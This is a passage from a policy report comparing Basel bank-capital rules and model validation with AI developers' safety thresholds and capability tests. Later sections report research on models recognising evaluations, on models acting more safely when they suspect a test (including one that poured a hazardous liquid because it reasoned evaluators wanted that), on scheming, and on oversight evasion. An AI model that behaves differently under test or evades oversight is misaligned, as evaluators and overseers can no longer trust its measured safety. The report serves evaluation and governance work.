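| M | Years until the borrower must repay | The loan, or a standard 2.5 | 2.5 |
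| b | Strength of the adjustment for longer loans | A formula set by the Committee | 0.137 |

In the formula, a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below a certain point. For a borrower with a 1% chance of default in a normal year, that point is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A one-in-a-thousand bad year for the economy brings every borrower closer to default, by an amount that depends on R. For this loan, the distance shrinks to 1.08 standard deviations, which raises the chance of default to 14%.

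The bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default, so its expected loss in the terrible year is 14.0% × 45% = 6.3% of the loan. Subtracting the ordinary loss of 0.45% leaves about 5.9%. The adjustment for the length of the loan multiplies this by 1.26, which gives a capital requirement of 7.4%, or about $74,000 for a loan of $1 million. The bank then multiplies the 7.4% by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum ratio, to get a risk weight of 92%, compared with 100% under the 1988 rules.

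The Committee based R partly on evidence and partly on convenience. For companies, R ranges from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, who are more likely to fail for reasons specific to them. Data from supervisors in the main financial centers supported this pattern. For household loans, the Committee partly worked backward, looking for values of R that would produce the same amounts of capital as large banks' own models.

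It also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, because accounting for the bank's other assets would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The formula therefore assumes a bank with many small, varied loans. It underestimates the risk of a bank that has lent mostly to one industry, and supervisors have to deal with that separately.

### Where the 99.9% came from

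The Basel Committee's proposal of January 2001 used a confidence level of 99.5%, which allows for a failure once in 200 years, and multiplied the result by a scaling factor. Banks then calculated what this would require of them. In November, *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals* (2001) described a version without the scaling factor. The Committee's working groups had raised the confidence level to 99.9% to cover some of what the factor had covered, and had reduced R for riskier borrowers.

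The new target was five times as strict, but the capital required for a loan with a 1% chance of default fell from 10% to 8%. For a loan with a 20% chance it fell from 50% to 30%, while for the safest borrowers it rose slightly. The 1988 rules had also required 8% for any ordinary company loan. The match reflected the Committee's aim of giving banks that adopted the simpler version of the new approach "a modest capital incentive relative to current capital requirements". *Results of Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2002) gives the same aim as a reason for testing the changes.

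The final formula kept the 99.9% and changed R again. In 2005, the Basel Committee said the level was so high because some of what counted as capital absorbed losses less well than shareholders' money, and because banks' estimates and the formula itself might be wrong. So the 99.9% is partly a tolerance for bank failures and partly a safety margin, not a forecast that each bank will fail once in a thousand years. Lowering the target to 99.5% would reduce the capital needed for the example loan from 7.4% to 4.6%, if everything else stayed the same.

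The Committee's judgment was reasonable because it could compare the formula's results with the 1988 requirement. Banks had operated under that requirement for over a decade, so a formula that gave wildly different results for ordinary loans would probably have been wrong. AI developers have no such record to check a threshold against. They could publish every term, as the Committee did, so that a critic who disagreed about R could change it and see the effect on K. But working backward from an acceptable answer is more dangerous for them, because a developer that already knows its next model's test scores could choose a tolerance that the model would meet.

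Koessler and colleagues argue that stating the tolerance in advance makes this harder. They acknowledge that it also gives a developer more reason to produce a low risk estimate. They think regulators have the best claim to set the tolerance.

### Safety margins and early-warning levels

The Committee combined its tolerance and its margin for error in the 99.9% figure, so nobody can tell how much of a bank's capital is for each. AI developers have tended to keep the two separate by describing the dangerous level of capability and acting some distance below it. They need this margin because tests are imperfect, models improve between tests, and users may find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

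Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer in case a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. With the buffer, the company expected that in most cases it would not have to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the policy's 2024 revision, quotes this explanation from the original.

A fixed multiple provides less protection when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer measures its margin in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, the product of a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about six months, since 35^0.5 ≈ 5.9. If the pace doubles, so that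 a year brings two years' growth, the same margin lasts about three months. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that this has already happened.

Specifying the margin as a length of time would be safer. It should cover the wait until the next assessment plus the time needed to put safeguards in place. Google's alert thresholds come close to this because they are timed to the next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate, but its framework gives no figure for the buffer, so outsiders can't tell when it has become too small.

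A developer can also attach a less demanding action to an earlier level. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached it, the company promised to begin testing for its automated-research threshold, specify the safeguards for that threshold in more detail, and have stronger security in place or nearly so. The checkpoint did not trigger the full safeguards. A false alarm at such a checkpoint wastes some staff time, so the checkpoint can be sensitive.

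In April 2026, Google added a different kind of early level, the tracked capability level. It marks a lesser harm that is worth preventing for its own sake, whereas an alert threshold gives advance warning of a severe harm.

Google has set two tracked levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A model reaches the other when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At both levels, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards but doesn't require the detailed safety argument it requires at a critical level. It has no tracked levels for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

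*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the new levels but finds their wording too vague. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the framework doesn't define the boundary between them. The review considers the level for evading oversight arguably the most important, but finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the early warning had been triggered.

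### Numbers or words

Most developers' thresholds have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six companies' biological thresholds and finds that they are nearly the same. All six companies are concerned about a model that gives people with limited expertise "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to make or use a biological weapon. But no company defines these words, which the forum admits makes it hard to compare the companies' judgments. In the invented example, a developer might call 1.5 times uplift insignificant because each group's chance of success would still be only 0.15%. With 200 attempts a year, that uplift would cause ten times as many extra attacks as the government tolerates.

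A partial solution is to describe the harm in words and give a number for its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' documents, accepts either this or a fully numerical statement. It gave one framework 0% on both measures because that framework referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

The main argument for defining thresholds in words rather than numbers is that numbers go out of date. Anthropic relied on this argument in October 2024, when it revised its policy and replaced several fixed rules about testing.

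| 2023 rule | 2024 replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen in advance | A written argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand |
| A sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how further training and better techniques would change the results | The science of testing can't yet support a precise figure |
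| 1% of compute spent on drawing out a model's abilities | As much effort as a realistic attacker would make | Specific methods go out of date |
| A full assessment after three months of improvements made after training | The same after six months | Teams were running tests so often that they had little time to improve them |

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic added that it had broken some of its own rules in the first year. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late and was unclear about how to record changes to other tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The lapses support better tracking more clearly than they support flexibility, because a company that finishes three days late can simply report it. The argument about immature science is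 stronger because, as the invented example shows, a precise limit can depend almost entirely on a guess.

SaferAI, an organization that rates developers' risk management, objected that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. It said Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, with too little detail about the tests, and that the public now had to trust the company on matters it could previously check.

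This overstates the change, since the 2024 policy still had numbers. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and it defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as roughly a thousandfold increase within a year. But SaferAI was right about the rules that Anthropic removed. An outsider with access to the records could have checked whether the company had spent 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, but whether it has matched the efforts of a realistic attacker is a matter of opinion. The longer interval between assessments also looks worse now than it did then. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, another commentary from the time, said six months was fine for the moment but would be uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

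Events since then partly support both sides. Anthropic's models saturated most of its automated tests for AI research, so a policy tied to them would have needed replacing, as the company had predicted. But the written argument that replaced the tests came to depend largely on the staff survey that METR criticized. Anthropic has revised the policy seven more times since 2024.

Numbers are most useful for things a developer controls, such as how often it tests, how much effort it puts in and how many months of warning its margin should provide, because setting them doesn't require an estimate of how many terrorists there are. The developer may have to describe the dangerous capability itself in words for now, but it can still write down beforehand which test results would change its mind. Even a badly chosen number lets people see when it changes. When Anthropic lowered its warning level for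 critical failures in the virus protocol, readers of the system card could compare the two figures and judge the company's reasons. If the level had been "few failures", Anthropic could have made the same change while keeping the same wording.

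## Validating the measurement behind a threshold

A well-chosen threshold is little use if the test behind it measures the wrong thing. Validation is an independent check that a measurement is fit for the decision it supports. It is separate from development, which means building the measurement and trying it out, and from auditing, which means checking whether an organization follows its own procedures.

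Developing Anthropic's virus-protocol test meant designing the task and the scoring. Validating it would mean finding out whether protocols with fewer critical failures work better in a real laboratory. An auditor would check whether Anthropic ran the test on schedule and whether anyone had validated it. An audit would have caught the set of tests that Anthropic finished three days late, but finishing a test on time doesn't show that its results predict anything.

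### US guidance for banks

Banks forecast their losses with risk models, which are statistical tools that use data about borrowers or markets. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking these models. The OCC's version (2011) divides validation into three parts. Validators examine whether the risk model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They monitor the risk model while the bank uses it, because a change in customers or markets can make it unsuitable. They also compare its forecasts with what happened, including through backtesting.

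The guidance also said that validators should generally have no stake in the result and should have explicit authority to challenge the developers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls the aim "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Banks had to review each risk model at least once a year. If a bank lacked the data to validate a model before using it, it had to tell senior management and add other controls.

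The OCC's guidance warned that people who use a risk model rarely question a result that benefits them, and this warning fits AI developers well. After the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose answers did not support its conclusion. A validator would have questioned some of the other eleven too. The OCC also told banks to track how often staff overrode a risk model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. Anthropic similarly overrode its survey's results when it reinterpreted those five answers.

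On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Risk models | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods only |
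| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the purpose, the method and the data |
| Validators | Generally people with no stake in the result | People independent enough to stay objective; rigor counts for more than organizational structure |
| Noncompliance | Supervisors expected banks to follow the principles | No criticism for noncompliance alone, though supervisors can still act on unsafe practices |
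| Generative AI | Not addressed | Outside the scope |

In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Shannon Kelly, a consultant and former regulator, welcomes the change, arguing that it ended box-ticking validations that did more to protect banks from their supervisors than to manage risk. That may be true of banks with strong validation teams. But a bank that neglects validation now has less to fear until something goes wrong, and an outsider can check a yearly review more easily than "sufficient independence". AI developers, who already choose their own methods, would learn more from the 2011 version.

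SR 26-2 covers older kinds of machine learning but leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out their own controls for them. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026), by the consulting firm CRA, discusses the agencies' planned request for information on the subject.

Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to generative AI systems, which can do far more than estimate a value. Hsu wrote that testing their performance is a different activity from validating them. That is a good reason not to validate Claude as if it were a credit-scoring formula. But a capability threshold depends on a narrower claim, such as "this model would not significantly help a novice make a weapon". A test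 result used to support such a claim is a prediction, and people can examine its assumptions, monitor it and compare it with outcomes.

### Basel's backtesting zones

The clearest example of outcomes analysis is in bank trading. Each day, a bank's risk model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. When the bank loses more than that, the Basel Committee counts an exception. A correct risk model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

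The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones. The multiplier in the table is a factor in the bank's capital requirement for trading.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Usually none |
| Amber, or yellow | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception | More capital, after hearing the bank's explanation |
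| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | More capital automatically, or a ban on using the risk model |

A bank can leave the green zone through bad luck. If each day has a 1% chance of an exception, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct risk model still has a 10.8% chance of five or more. If 100 banks all had perfect risk models, about 11 would be outside the green zone in a typical year.

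Supervisors could avoid punishing those banks by choosing a higher cut-off, but then they would accept more bad risk models. The error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show how steep the trade-off is:

| Reject at | Correct risk models rejected | Accepted despite exceptions on 2% of days | Accepted despite exceptions on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
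| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

If supervisors rejected every risk model with five or more exceptions, they would reject one correct model in nine and still accept almost half of those that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off could keep both errors low, so it made the supervisory response stronger as the number of exceptions rose.

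The size of the response is also based on how far the bank's estimate appears to fall short. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the estimate covers 98% of days instead of 99%. On a bell curve, the 99% point is 2.326 standard deviations from the average and the 98% point is 2.054, so the estimate needs to be 2.326 ÷ 2.054 ≈ 1.13 times as large. Multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives the rule's multiplier of 1.70. When it chose the multipliers, the Committee took into account that real trading losses are more extreme than a bell curve implies.

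Frontier developers also get amber results, such as Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology, but they have few agreed responses to them. A framework could specify in advance what the developer must do after such a result, for example limit the release and monitor it more closely while running a better test. The developer would then not have to choose between a full halt and no action when the evidence supports neither.

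Another of the Committee's rules would transfer easily to AI. If a bank cannot calculate its estimate or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank cannot improve its record by losing data. Likewise, an AI developer that skips a test or runs out of time to finish it could count the model as having crossed the threshold on that test.

### The European Central Bank's review

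Backtesting works well for trading because banks get a new result every day. Evidence about risk models for loans accumulates more slowly, so European supervisors sent in inspectors. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, many of which use their own risk models to calculate risk weights. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, supervisors worried that these calculations differed between banks for reasons unrelated to risk. The ECB began a review in 2016 and published the results in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021).

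The European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 on-site investigations of risk models at 65 banks, mostly between 2017 and 2019. It checked nearly all the models for trading losses and for losses when a trading partner fails to pay. Banks had too many loan risk models to check them all, so the ECB selected those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. Inspectors used the same data requests and techniques at every bank, and the ECB approved its decisions in batches so that it could compare banks.

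The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious. The weakest area was banks' estimates of LGD, the term in the Basel formula for the share of a loan that a bank loses after a default. Among investigations of household and small-business loans that checked LGD, 95% found at least one serious problem with it, compared with 67% for the chance of default. For loans to large companies and other banks, the difficulty was that few of those borrowers default and some banks had struggled to find representative data.

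The ECB let banks keep using their risk models, but 74% of its 253 decisions included at least one restriction, such as a required change to an estimate. The restrictions and approved changes raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models. At an 8% minimum ratio, banks need €22 billion more capital to cover this increase. Their capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

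These figures overstate how careless the banks had been. Some deficiencies came from national supervisors' different readings of the rules, or from draft rules that were not yet in force. The 12% increase is also partly due to the ECB's method, because the ECB imposed restrictions when a bank held too little capital but had no similar reason to act when a bank held too much. Still, the inspectors found serious problems even though the banks had validation teams and supervisors had approved these risk models. The ECB (2021) said it was particularly important for banks to strengthen their internal validation.

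The review is also relevant to whether thresholds should be set in numbers or words. Where the rules let banks design their own approach, the ECB often asked for better documentation and justification. It was more likely to require a change, which could directly affect capital, when the rules were specific. An inspector of AI frameworks could likewise ask a developer to explain better why a model's help was not "significant", but would struggle to prove the developer wrong.

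The review took five years, and banks had more than a year to correct most of the problems, which would be too slow for AI. The ECB dealt with the delay by putting restrictions into effect before banks had finished making corrections. An AI inspector could similarly require a wider safety margin until the developer fixes a faulty test.

### Whether a test predicts uplift

Capability tests are useful for a biological threshold only if high scores correspond to real help for people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.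 Half could use the internet without AI, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. But they had trouble choosing DNA fragments because the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

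Computer-based tests gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which people with AI scored slightly lower than those without it.

The participants, tasks and comparisons differed between these studies, so the difference between their results does not measure the error in a screen test. But together they suggest that a large improvement on a screen test does not guarantee a large improvement at the bench. That supports using screen tests only to rule out that a threshold has been crossed.

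In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a framework required safeguards at a doubling, this result wouldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold. The models tested are now well over a year old, and participants might do better with current ones.

One trial gives only one point on the curve that links test scores to uplift. To validate a test, researchers would need to run trials with weaker and stronger models and find that higher scores go with more uplift. The OCC distinguishes between checking that a risk model ranks cases correctly and checking that its numbers are right, and correct ranking would be a good start for AI. If a new model scores no higher than one that gave little help in a laboratory, a developer has some basis for saying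 it is below the threshold, but the developer needs a new trial if the score is much higher.

Researchers can learn more from each trial by measuring partial progress. Very few of Hong and colleagues' participants finished, but the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The Basel Committee takes a similar approach when it backtests a bank's losses over one day, even though the capital requirement concerns longer periods. In both cases, the more frequent outcome is useful only if it is closely related to the one that matters.

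### Whether the model showed its full ability

A low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out a model's ability, as with Opus 4.6 and its standard scaffold. Bank validators address this kind of problem by benchmarking, which means comparing a risk model's output with that of an independently built alternative. For an AI test, a second team could try to beat the developer's score on the same model, using its own prompts and tools. If the second team scores much higher, the developer's score was too low, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much margin the developer needs.

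The choice of prompt alone can change a measurement. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell evaluations from real use by asking them to classify transcripts of both kinds. Prompts that worked very well for one model sometimes did little better than chance for another. A fixed set of prompts understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results also depended on which AI system had written the real-use transcripts, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers and could change which models ranked highest.

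A threshold test is meant to find out what each model can do, so testers should look for the prompts that work best with each one, even if giving every model the same prompts may be fair for a public ranking. They should choose the prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another, as Li and colleagues did when they checked their method. Otherwise, the score may be too high because the prompts happened to suit those tasks.

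### Whether the model behaves differently when tested

Li and colleagues ran their full test on 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family, so tests are getting easier for models to recognize. The study measured only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and a model that can may still behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

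*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots and may face hazardous tasks, provides some evidence on how models behave when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other runs. The study's two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

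The suspicion may not have caused the safer behavior. An obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but then decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

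If suspicion does change behavior, a developer could misread its own progress. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 24% of runs when it suspects a test and 39% when it does not. If it is suspicious in a fifth of test runs, the developer measures

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

If a later version suspects it is being tested in four fifths of runs and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate of unsafe behavior falls to 27%. That is a quarter lower than before, but the rate outside tests is still 39%.

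*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model behaves differently under test, whatever the reason. It cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming (covertly pursuing unapproved goals) reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing tests. A developer in that position can still report that its model did not deceive anyone in tests, but it needs more evidence to say the same about ordinary use.

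Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test is only a partial check, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues describe several studies in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition and changed the model's safety-related behavior. A developer could run important tests both with and without those signals and use the worse result. Outside evaluators would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

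### Who checks the tests

Most published frameworks contain little about independent checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for their commitments on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, and only Anthropic's framework describes a similar position in detail. These scores reflect only what the documents contain. A company may do more in practice, but outsiders can't hold it to checks it hasn't promised.

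METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research have come closest to validation in the banking sense. METR was competent to challenge the company's evidence and willing to publish its criticism. But under SR 11-7, staff who controlled a bank's risk models also had the authority to restrict their use, and the ECB could order a bank to change an estimate. A reviewer that can only publish its findings depends on the developer to respond.

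Limited access also makes validation difficult, as it does for banks that buy a risk model from a company that keeps its code secret. The OCC told these banks to demand the seller's test results, vary the inputs to see how the output changed, and compare the forecasts with their own experience. Outside evaluators can do much of this with an AI model through its public interface, but they can't see failed tests that the developer chose not to report.

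Kelly proposes a nonprofit certification body with confidential access to companies' algorithms and training data. This could spare each customer from repeating the same tests, and companies might disclose more to it than to a possible competitor. But a single certifier could spread a mistake across the industry. If every developer relied on the same flawed biology test, a second certified result would add no new evidence. To avoid this, the body would have to commission different tests from separate teams and publish their disagreements.

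### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an evaluator runs a dangerous task n times and the model never succeeds. If its true chance of success is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives these bounds:

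| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (3/n gives 30%) |
| 77 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 77 people had access to AI. Even if all of them had failed, the result would have been consistent with a chance of success of up to 3.8%. In the invented attack example, 20 groups try each year and the government tolerates a total of 0.03 successful attacks a year. A 3.8% chance of success per group would mean 0.76 successful attacks a year, about 25 times the limit. To show by this method that the chance is below the example's limit of 0.15% per group, researchers would need about 2,000 participants and no successes.

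Automated tests can easily reach such numbers, but the runs may not be independent. If an evaluator repeats 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model behaves much the same way each time, the evidence is closer to 50 runs than to 1,000, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If a model recognizes the test and holds back, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it.

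Bank capital has the same limit. The Basel formula is meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. Thirty years without a larger loss would show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 10%, and confirming the 0.1% figure directly would take about 3,000 years without one.

### Backtesting forecasts instead of catastrophes

Developers can backtest their forecasts of what models will be able to do, rather than wait for a catastrophe to validate a threshold. If Anthropic recorded the informal forecasts in its 2024 policy as numbers before each test, it could later check how often they were wrong.

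For example, before testing a new model, a developer could state a score on each test that it thinks the model has only a 10% chance of exceeding. A higher score is an exception, like a trading loss above the bank's estimate. After 20 such forecasts, a good forecaster should have about two exceptions. The Basel Committee starts its amber zone where the probability of that many exceptions or fewer reaches 95% for a correct risk model, and its red zone where it reaches 99.99%. The same rule gives these zones for 20 independent forecasts:

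| Zone | Exceptions in 20 forecasts | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 3 | Keep the current safety margin |
| Amber | 4 to 7 | Widen the margin and explain each exception |
| Red | 8 or more | Stop relying on forecasts to show that a model is below a threshold |

A good forecaster would still fall outside the green zone 13% of the time. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to events that really had a 30% chance would fall outside it 89% of the time, so even 20 forecasts can reveal serious overconfidence. Twenty tests of one model would be much weaker evidence, because a single unexpected advance could raise all the scores together. The developer should therefore spread its forecasts over several models and different kinds of ability.

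The OCC similarly advised banks to start comparing early results with forecasts soon after they begin using a risk model with a long horizon, while they continue to collect data for a full backtest. It warned that the early results complement the full backtest but cannot replace it. For AI, good forecasts of test scores would show that a developer can anticipate its models' abilities. Showing that those scores predict harm would still take laboratory trials and evidence from real incidents.

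Incidents can also count as exceptions, and the break-in at Hugging Face would be one for OpenAI. Banks must document and explain every exception. A developer with the same duty would have to publish what it had expected of the model involved, which test that expectation was based on, and which other models it had judged by the same test.

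## How bank supervisors have revised risk weights

When validation shows that a threshold is wrong, the next step is to recalibrate it by changing its number, or the formula behind it, to fit the evidence. The Basel Committee has recalibrated its risk weights twice since it set the first ones in 1988. Each revision took many years and fixed one fault but left another.

### The flat weights of 1988

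Under the 1988 agreement, now known as Basel I, a loan to a company had a risk weight of 100% whether the borrower was a profitable oil producer or an airline close to bankruptcy.

The formula that the Committee adopted in 2004 gives an idea of how much this missed. For a company with a 0.1% yearly chance of default, it requires capital of about 2.4% of the loan. For a company with a 5% chance, it requires about 12%. Basel I required 8% for both. Suppose a bank can lend $100 million to either kind of company, and earns these invented profits after its costs and expected losses:

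| | Safer companies | Riskier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Capital required by Basel I | $8 million | $8 million |
| Return on that capital | 6% | 15% |
| Capital required by the 2004 formula | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| Return on that capital | 21% | 10% |

The flat weight made the riskier loans more than twice as profitable for shareholders, although the safer loans would have been more profitable if capital had matched the risk. A bank with $50 million in each kind could sell the safer loans and lend the money to riskier companies without changing its 8% capital ratio. Under the later formula, its required capital would rise from $7.2 million to $12 million.

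Banks also exploited the boundaries between categories. Basel I counted half of an unused corporate credit line if it ran for more than a year, and none of it if it was shorter. A $100 million line therefore required $4 million of capital if it ran for 366 days and none if it ran for 364, so banks sold 364-day lines and renewed them. The 2004 rules counted 20% of the shorter lines, which raised the requirement for a $100 million line from nothing to $1.6 million.

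In *Just get it done*, a speech given as Secretary General of the Basel Committee, Esho (2025) concluded that simple rules such as Basel I are fairly easy to put into practice but also easy to arbitrage. Banks arbitrage a rule when they arrange their business to need less capital without taking less risk.

### Internal models and the 2013 comparisons

Basel II came sixteen years after Basel I. Under it, banks without approval to use their own risk estimates used the "standardized approach", a longer list of fixed weights. On that list, the weight for ordinary home loans fell from 50% to 35%.

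Letting the other banks use their own estimates dealt with the flat weight, but a bank could then reduce its capital requirement by lowering its estimate of a borrower's risk. According to Esho, investors lost confidence in risk-weighted ratios during the 2007–2009 crisis and compared banks by simple leverage instead.

To test how far banks' risk estimates could be trusted, the Basel Committee asked 15 international banks to calculate the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolio, made up mostly of simple positions. The highest and lowest results were far apart, according to the Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). About a quarter of the spread came from multipliers that supervisors had imposed on individual banks, usually without disclosing them. A few choices in how banks built their risk models explained most of the variation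 due to the models.

The second exercise covered loans. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 banks rated many of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. For some outliers, this disagreement was enough to move a 10% capital ratio to 8% or 12%. A bank with $10 million of capital could report risk-weighted assets anywhere from $83 million to $125 million for the same loans. Most banks fell within a narrower range. In a sample of over 100 banks, most of the variation in risk weights reflected real differences in what the banks owned.

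AI developers could run the same exercise by having several companies' evaluation teams assess the same set of models against one threshold. If the teams ranked the models in the same order but disagreed about which had crossed the threshold, they would need to agree on a common level for it. They would need better tests if they disagreed about the order.

### The output floor

The Committee responded with Basel III, which came in two stages. The first, between 2010 and 2014, raised the amount and quality of capital that banks needed but left the risk weights largely unchanged. It also added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe they are. In Europe, the average ratio of the highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets rose from 6.5% in 2011 to 13.5% in 2017, but investors had stopped trusting the risk weights used to calculate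 it.

In December 2017, the Committee agreed on the second stage, which included the output floor. A bank may still use its own risk models, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own models) and (72.5% × standardized approach)

As the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017) put it, the floor caps the saving from internal models at 27.5%. In an example from the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's models give a total of 76 and the standardized approach gives 140. The floor is

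0.725 × 140 = 101.5

so the bank must use 101.5. If these are millions of dollars, its 8% minimum rises from $6.1 million to $8.1 million, an increase of a third.

A floor becomes outdated when the weights used to calculate it do. This happened to the Basel II floor, which was based on the 1988 rules. The Committee therefore revised the standardized weights at the same time as the floor. According to a summary on riskcompliance.biz, the Committee replaced the flat weight for home loans with weights that depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. These now range from 20% for a loan of up to half the home's value to 70% for a loan larger than the home's value.

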